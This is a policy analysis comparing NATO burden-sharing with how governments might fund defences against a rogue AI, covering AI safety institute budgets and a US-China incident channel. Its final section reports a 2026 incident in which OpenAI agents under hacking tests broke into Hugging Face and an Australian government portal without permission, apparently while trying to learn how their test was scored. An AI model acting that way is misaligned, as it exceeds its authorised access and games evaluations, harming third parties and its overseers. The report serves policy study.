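In a short crisis, governments can contribute only what they already have, which may include trained people, spare computers, backup communications and legal authority to shut things down. Free-riding would mostly have happened years earlier, when they decided whether to put these in place.

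Preparing for a rogue AI before it attacks resembles NATO between 1990 and 2013, when most members saw little danger and spent little on defence. States may be in a worse position this time, because NATO members still had the equipment and command structure they had built against the Soviet Union, and states preparing for a rogue AI would have much less to draw on. The peace of the 1990s was also real, whereas governments that ignore a rogue AI might be making a mistake. Even if similar neglect of AI would be unwise, it doesn't follow that NATO's cuts were.

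Some preparation is easier to fund than the rest. Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable" and thinks governments can install automatic circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, since stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have something similar, but planning drastic shutdowns requires authority at the highest level. His optimism about resilience is plausible because so many of its benefits are private. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give governments and developers separate duties. They want governments to help protect model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model, and both to improve safety practices. Developers have their own reasons to protect those files from theft, so this work should also attract money before a crisis.

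Once an attack is under way, the states bordering Russia after 2022 are the better comparison. Governments that expect to be attacked next would probably make large sacrifices without first working out what their neighbours will contribute. They would quickly be willing to help, but might have little to offer.

Chatham House (2026) finds that lasting systems of international governance have more often been created after disasters than in anticipation of them. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. Chatham House's case studies also suggest that governing in a crisis works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. Players in all four of RAND's exercises said international cooperation would be vital, and they likewise wanted a channel to China in place beforehand because setting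 one up during the attack would take too long.

This makes a severe first attack especially dangerous. A small attack might frighten governments into preparing for a larger one, as Russia's annexation of Crimea did to some extent, but the first attack may not be small.

### Six predictions

The table lists predictions about AI based on the NATO record. High confidence means a probability of at least 80%, and moderate means 60–80%. The probabilities are judgements, not estimates from a model.

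| Prediction | NATO finding behind it | Confidence | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a major attack, governments spend more on protecting their own infrastructure than on shared defences against a rogue AI | Private benefits keep small allies spending; common funding is tiny | High | Shared programmes receive more money for several years running |
| The United States, China and their companies pay for most technical countermeasures | The nuclear powers' share of costs exceeded their estimated share of benefits from 1965 to 1992 | High | Other countries together pay for more than half |
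| Rich states pay to close dangerous gaps in poor states that are willing to cooperate | Larger allies patrol Baltic airspace and station troops in Lithuania | Moderate | Known, affordable gaps stay open for years because nobody pays |
| After an attack, states that expect to be hit next give the largest share of their income | States bordering Russia spend far more than similar-sized allies elsewhere | Moderate | Exposed states give no more than safer states of similar size and wealth |
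| States with established programmes barely cut them when others spend more | A 1% rise by all other allies lowers an ally's spending by 0.21–0.31% over 15 years | Moderate | Established programmes shrink by a tenth or more when others double theirs, with no change in the danger |
| In a crisis lasting weeks, most useful help comes from people, equipment and plans that existed before it | Budgets took years to respond to Crimea and at least a year after 2022 | High | States with no preparation supply most of the useful help |

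The prediction about established programmes needs the most care, because a government with no defence against a rogue AI has nothing to cut and can free-ride by never starting one. NATO's members hardly react to one another's spending partly because they already have soldiers to pay and ships on order. A study of changes in existing budgets alone would miss free-riding by governments that never start. It would be better to test whether countries with similar incomes and fears start fewer programmes when they expect an ally to protect them.

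Governments could also meet the prediction about infrastructure by relabelling other spending. Much of what protects a power station from a rogue AI also protects it from criminals and foreign spies. NATO's 1.5% category shows how easily a finance ministry can count such spending towards a new purpose. To judge whether a government is preparing for a rogue AI, one would have to look for purchases it would not otherwise have made.

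To test the prediction about exposed states, researchers would need to rank countries by exposure before an attack. Otherwise they could explain any country's generosity by saying it must have been afraid. Factors in the ranking could include how much a country depends on connected systems, how many large data centres it has and whether its essential services have manual backups.

### If everyone would die, why would anyone free-ride?

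A common objection is that extinction leaves no one to free-ride on. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for an international ban on building superhuman AI, takes this view on its website. The page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that a country that seriously understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for its own people.

Fear would certainly make countries contribute more, but a country that wants to survive can still prefer that others pay. Suppose ten countries each value their survival at 1,000 units. If they spend nothing, none will survive, and every 10 units they spend in total halves the risk. If each considers only its own survival, they stop at about 61 units, when the risk is about 1.4%, because another unit would reduce each country's expected loss by less than 1. If they counted one another's survival too,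 they would spend about 94 units and reduce the risk to 0.14%.

If the countries split the bill equally, the extra 33 units would cost each of them 3.3 and be worth about 13 to each. So they would all gain from a binding agreement, but none would pay for another unit alone. With ten equal countries, the remaining risk is ten times the best level, however much each values its survival. If one country valued its survival a little more than the rest, it would pay for everything.

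The objection is stronger if everyone knows how much effort will save them and that anything less will fail. Each country's contribution could then decide whether it survives. But nobody is likely to know that amount for a rogue AI, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation collapses when people don't know how much is needed. The Cold War also gives reason for doubt, because a nuclear war could have destroyed every member of NATO in 1964, yet the United States spent nearly three times as large a share of its income on defence as Denmark did.

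The website's argument also depends on governments taking the danger seriously. If they don't agree that it exists, they may not sign the treaty or pay for a defence.

### An enemy without a border

Distance from Russia is the best guide to which NATO members spend heavily today. A rogue AI could attack through a network from anywhere, so no country would border the threat as Lithuania borders Russia.

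Some countries would still be more exposed than others. A country whose hospitals can fall back on paper records has less to lose from a network attack. The AI might also threaten countries one at a time, and those it had just threatened would have the clearest reason to act. In NATO too, a government's belief that its own territory could be next probably matters more than distance itself.

However, richer countries may be more exposed to an AI. The countries that depend most on connected systems are often rich, and the United States and China have many of the largest data centres. In NATO, fear weakens the link between size and burden because the Baltic states are small and exposed to Russia. Against an AI, fear could strengthen that link, and the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser found for 1964 might return. Free-riding by small countries would not fully explain it, because some of them would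 have less to protect.

The pattern would also be unstable, because an AI could change targets in a day, while borders rarely change. Countries could find it hard to build a defence around a fixed group of frontline states, as NATO has done, and might need reserves of people and equipment that they could send anywhere.

### One alliance, one dominant member

NATO is only one alliance, and one member supplies most of its spending. Repeating a test on the same 15 or 30 countries every year doesn't provide many independent cases. Joshua Alley's study of 204 alliances found little support for the idea that small members free-ride, so NATO's unequal shares in the 1960s may not be typical.

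This is the most serious of the objections, because a coalition against a rogue AI would probably have two leading members. Going by the two-ally model, where contributions add up, the shares would be more equal but the shortfall would be worse than with one leader. For best-shot tasks, each leader might also wait for the other to act.

The American and Chinese governments also distrust each other far more than most NATO members do. Mistrust can increase total effort if it leads both countries to develop their own countermeasures, as it led France to build its own nuclear force. It is more damaging when they have to share warnings or shut down networks together. The players in RAND's exercises thought they would need Beijing's help, whereas NATO could organise its defence without Moscow's.

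## What governments have contributed so far to guarding against loss of control of AI

Several governments have set up public bodies that test advanced AI models or prepare for incidents, but governments have not built a joint defence against a rogue AI. The budgets of these bodies offer a first, weak test of the exploitation hypothesis, which predicts that the largest economies will spend the largest percentage of their national income.

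### Public budgets

DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26. The institute says it tests leading models before companies release them and tells British and allied officials about new capabilities and risks.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from House members. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording as "up to" $10 million, so this is a ceiling. NIST proposed raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), but Congress would have to approve the increase.

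Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Taproot Edmonton's *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (2026) reports that a national strategy of June 2026 also lists $50 million for the institute. This may be the same money.

Japan's figure comes from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office plan for strengthening the country's institute, which also gives the British, American and Japanese staff numbers below. The shares were calculated for this report from rounded 2025 GDP figures (£3 trillion, ¥650 trillion, C$3.2 trillion and $30 trillion).

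| Public body | Budget | Period | Per million of GDP | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | 22 | Over 200 (September 2025) |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | ¥8.8 billion | Supplementary budget, fiscal 2025 | 14 | 31 (April 2026) |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10 million a year | Average over five years | 3 | – |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | 0.3 | About 30 (2024) |

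South Korea, Singapore and China are missing because no comparable budget is readily available for them. South Korea set up its institute inside a government research body. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported at the institute's launch in 2024 that it was short of people.

The EU is missing for the same reason, but its staff numbers are public. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced models, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the office's compliance unit and its unit for the risks of the most advanced models employ 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

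### A middle-sized state pays the most

The United States, the largest economy in the table, pays the smallest share of its GDP. Britain pays about nine times as much money, which is more than 60 times as much as a share of GDP.

Four countries are too few for a statistical test. Spearman's rank correlation between size and share is −0.4, but only a perfect match between the two rankings, which would occur by chance one time in 24, would be significant at the 5% level.

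Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so the pure public good model with two allies could explain Britain's lead only if the British government gave testing about eight times as much weight as the American government did. Private benefits are a more likely explanation. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the British institute has privileged access to leading models, so Britain can learn early what they might do to its own networks. Britain may also gain influence and prestige, as small NATO members did by paying generously for shared facilities.

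Japan's recent behaviour doesn't look like free-riding either. The Cabinet Office complains that the Japanese institute has far less money and far fewer people than the British and American ones. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to build it up to 200 people, to match Britain. (The plan itself is slower, with 60 people within about a year and 100 within about three.)

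Japan's aims include tests of what models write in Japanese, safety research on robots that work beside people, and more influence over international standards. British tests supply little of this, so Britain's 200 staff gave Japan less reason to hire fewer people than they would have if testing were a pure public good. Japan may still have relied on others in the past, because the Cabinet Office admits that its institute had lacked the resources to evaluate models itself and had mostly written guides for companies.

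### How little the ranking can bear

The four budgets total about $160 million, little more than half the cost of NATO's munitions store at Powidz in Poland. The sums are so small that one budget decision can change the ranking. For example, Japan's previous supplementary budget gave its institute ¥380 million, or about 0.6 per million of GDP, which would have put Japan behind Canada.

The bodies also do different work. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the American centre:

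- the spread of AI through the American economy
- support for American AI abroad
- competition with China
- secure deployment
- protection of American AI from adversaries

Some of this work could help prevent a loss of control, but none of the five mentions that risk. Much of it would mainly benefit the United States, so even the 0.3 may overstate what Americans pay through the centre for everyone's safety. Japan's ¥8.8 billion includes the research on robots and probably covers more than one year's work.

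Secret spending could overturn the ranking. The United States would match Britain's share if its intelligence agencies and armed forces were spending another $650 million on the problem, which is less than 0.1% of the American defence budget. China's spending is even harder to judge.

Companies probably pay for much more safety work than governments do, although there is no reliable figure for their spending. Chatham House put private American investment in AI at $110 billion. If 0.15% of that went to safety, it would match the four public budgets combined. Safety spending would be hard to measure even with full access to the companies' accounts, because some of it also improves the product.

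A government can also contribute by making companies pay for safety. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and safety measures from their developers, and impose sanctions. This costs the EU little beyond the AI Office's salaries. Many of the leading developers are American, so American shareholders may bear part of the cost of European rules that make people safer everywhere. This contribution doesn't appear in a table of public budgets.

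### Networks and pooled research

The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. China is not a member. The United States started the network, and Britain now coordinates it.

Members of the network take on separate tasks. Japan has led work on joint testing, hosted a workshop and organised another event with Singapore. This arrangement resembles a NATO operation more than NATO's common funding, since the country that does the work seems to pay for it. Members also work together outside the network. In January 2026, Korea AISI hosted a four-day exchange that the US State Department convened on the risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

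Some research money is pooled. The British institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human values. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes it as a C$29 million initiative. Canada's C$1 million pledge is about 3% of the total and a tenth of its own institute's average annual budget.

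Contributions appear to be voluntary, as they are for Ukraine's PURL weapons packages. If so, a larger Canadian contribution does not trigger a larger British one, and countries that gave nothing can still read the published results. Canada has larger sums for AI projects that benefit its own economy. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* lists C$100 million to help small and medium-sized businesses build and use AI, twice what the safety institute was promised.

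### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, are also beginning to set up a way to warn each other. Their previous official AI dialogue was in May 2024, and Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed two years later to start a new one, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The first session was part of trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to create a channel for AI incidents at a summit in Washington later that month.

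Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

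Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. That promise covers how each country uses its own AI and doesn't settle how either would report an AI's escape.

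The rivalry has continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

A channel for warnings costs almost nothing to run. Each government contributes candour, which can embarrass it. Suppose an AI escapes in one country. Warning the other country would spare it a loss of 20 units, but the government that admits the escape would lose 2 units through embarrassment, after counting any help it gets. If this could happen only once, that government would stay silent.

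A government may share a warning if it expects to need warnings itself. If each country has a 10% chance of an AI escape every year, and withholding a warning would end the arrangement, then keeping the arrangement is worth 1.8 units a year to each side. A government will then send the warning if it values next year's welfare at least 53% as much as this year's. If the chance is only 1% a year, it must value next year's welfare at least 92% as much. A promise to share warnings is therefore weakest for the rarest incidents, which may also be the worst. The promise also depends on the other side eventually finding out that a warning was withheld.

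The two governments could practise warning each other about smaller incidents, where admitting a failure does less harm. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had met to create a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of threats. Routine warnings would give each side some evidence of how honest the other is.

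### Who found out first in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a report covered by AFP, nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack (*Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026). OpenAI published its own account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

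| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, publish detailed reports |

Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and the detailed reports came more than six weeks after the attack ended. Companies and private research groups did most of the publicly known work. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

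The agents in this contained incident acted without permission, but their developer could still stop them. They were therefore not a rogue AI in the sense used here, though a Fortune headline called the incident a "rogue AI attack". METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. Australia belongs to the network of AI institutes and is an American ally, so the two governments already had ways to discuss the incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it would be unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

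His point is more worrying because even OpenAI had not established until 20 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing could have asked Washington about it on the first day, and Washington might have truthfully replied that it knew nothing. Governments can use a hotline to share only what they know, so its speed depends on how quickly AI companies can trace what their own systems have done and tell their governments.
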